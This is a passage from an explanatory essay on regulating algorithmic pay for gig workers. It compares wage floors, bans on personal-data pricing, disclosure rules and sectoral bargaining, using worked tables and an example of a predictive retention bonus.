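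A pay floor can also limit what a company gains from personal data. In the earlier example, each hour of work was worth $21 to a company, and the lowest hourly wages five people would accept were $8, $10, $12, $14 and $16.

| Rule | Hourly wages | People hired | Company's gain | Workers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the company knows each person's lowest wage | $8, $10, $12, $14 and $16 | 5 | $45 | $0 |
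| Ban on personal data | $14 for everyone | 4 | $28 | $12 |
| $12 floor | $12, $12, $12, $14 and $16 | 5 | $39 | $6 |
| $14 floor | $14, $14, $14, $14 and $16 | 5 | $33 | $12 |
| $16 floor | $16 for everyone | 5 | $25 | $20 |

A $14 wage floor gives workers as much as the data ban and keeps the fifth person employed. A $12 floor gives them half as much, and any floor above $21 would leave nobody employed. To set a floor, the regulator therefore needs a reasonable estimate of what the work is worth. It doesn't need one for a data ban, because the company chooses the single wage.

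The Platform Work Directive could create a pay floor in another way. Where a platform controls someone's work, national law must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees are entitled to any national minimum wage. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned under €4 an hour after expenses. The French minimum wage is roughly three times as high. Employee status could help workers like these far more than an explanation of the algorithm would.

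### Bargaining for a whole sector

Ride-hailing drivers in Massachusetts and California can now seek a union without becoming employees. Massachusetts voters approved the change in November 2024, and California passed its law in 2025. Both laws provide for one negotiation covering the whole sector, so a company that agrees to higher pay doesn't have to worry that a rival will undercut it.

An organization needs the support of 25 percent of active drivers in Massachusetts, or 30 percent in California, to become their bargaining representative. These thresholds are low because drivers have no common workplace and many leave within months. The drawback is that a minority can choose the organization that represents all drivers.

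States that let drivers bargain collectively have to supervise the agreements, because antitrust law treats independent contractors as separate businesses and drivers who agree on a common rate could be fixing prices. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Seattle's earlier bargaining law was not immune from antitrust claims, partly because the state didn't actively supervise the negotiations. Massachusetts and California therefore give state officials a role in approving agreements.

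A union could negotiate a minimum rate, but it could also ask for things that are hard to write into a statute, such as a published bonus schedule or regular access to dispatch records. In the IBM Japan dispute, the union obtained the list of data used by the company's pay tool, which shows that such demands can succeed. Success still depends on whether drivers can put pressure on the company. A strike is difficult when the company can raise its offers until enough people log on, although the amount this costs also puts pressure on the company.

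### The retention bonus under three rules

Omar's $100 bonus shows how these approaches differ. He and Priya each completed 40 trips at an average of $15, but the software offered a bonus only to him, because it predicted that he would quit.

| Rule | Omar's week | Priya's week |
|---|---|---|
| None | $700 | $600 |
| Data ban; the company drops the bonus | $600 | $600 |
| Data ban; the company offers it to everyone | $700 | $700 |
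| Disclosure | $700 | $600 |
| $17 floor per trip, with bonuses on top | $780 | $680 |
| $17 floor per trip, counting bonuses | $700 | $680 |

Colorado's bill would almost certainly have prohibited the bonus. The bill counted bonuses as wages, and a prediction that Omar will leave concerns neither his seniority nor the tasks he was hired to do. It was stricter on wages than on prices, since a company could have offered a discount to a customer who asked to cancel. Even a published $100 offer to anyone who hadn't driven for 30 days might have been illegal, because the exception for published conditions applied only to prices. The ban would end the unequal treatment, but Priya would gain only if the company spent the bonus money on everyone. It could instead keep the $15 average and pay no bonuses.

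Under the Platform Work Directive, the company could probably keep the bonus but would have to explain that driving less makes an offer more likely. Priya could then try to trigger an offer by staying home. She would lose $600 in pay by taking a week off for a chance at $100, so the explanation would mainly help drivers who have other work. She still wouldn't learn what Omar received, though her representatives could see how the system works and object to it.

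The floor helps Priya most reliably, because it raises her pay by $80 whether or not the company explains anything. If bonuses come on top of the floor, the gap between the two drivers stays at $100. If bonuses count toward the floor, Omar's $700 already averages $17.50 a trip, so his pay doesn't change and the gap shrinks to $20. Either way, the company can keep using its prediction, and it may respond to the higher cost by letting fewer drivers log on.
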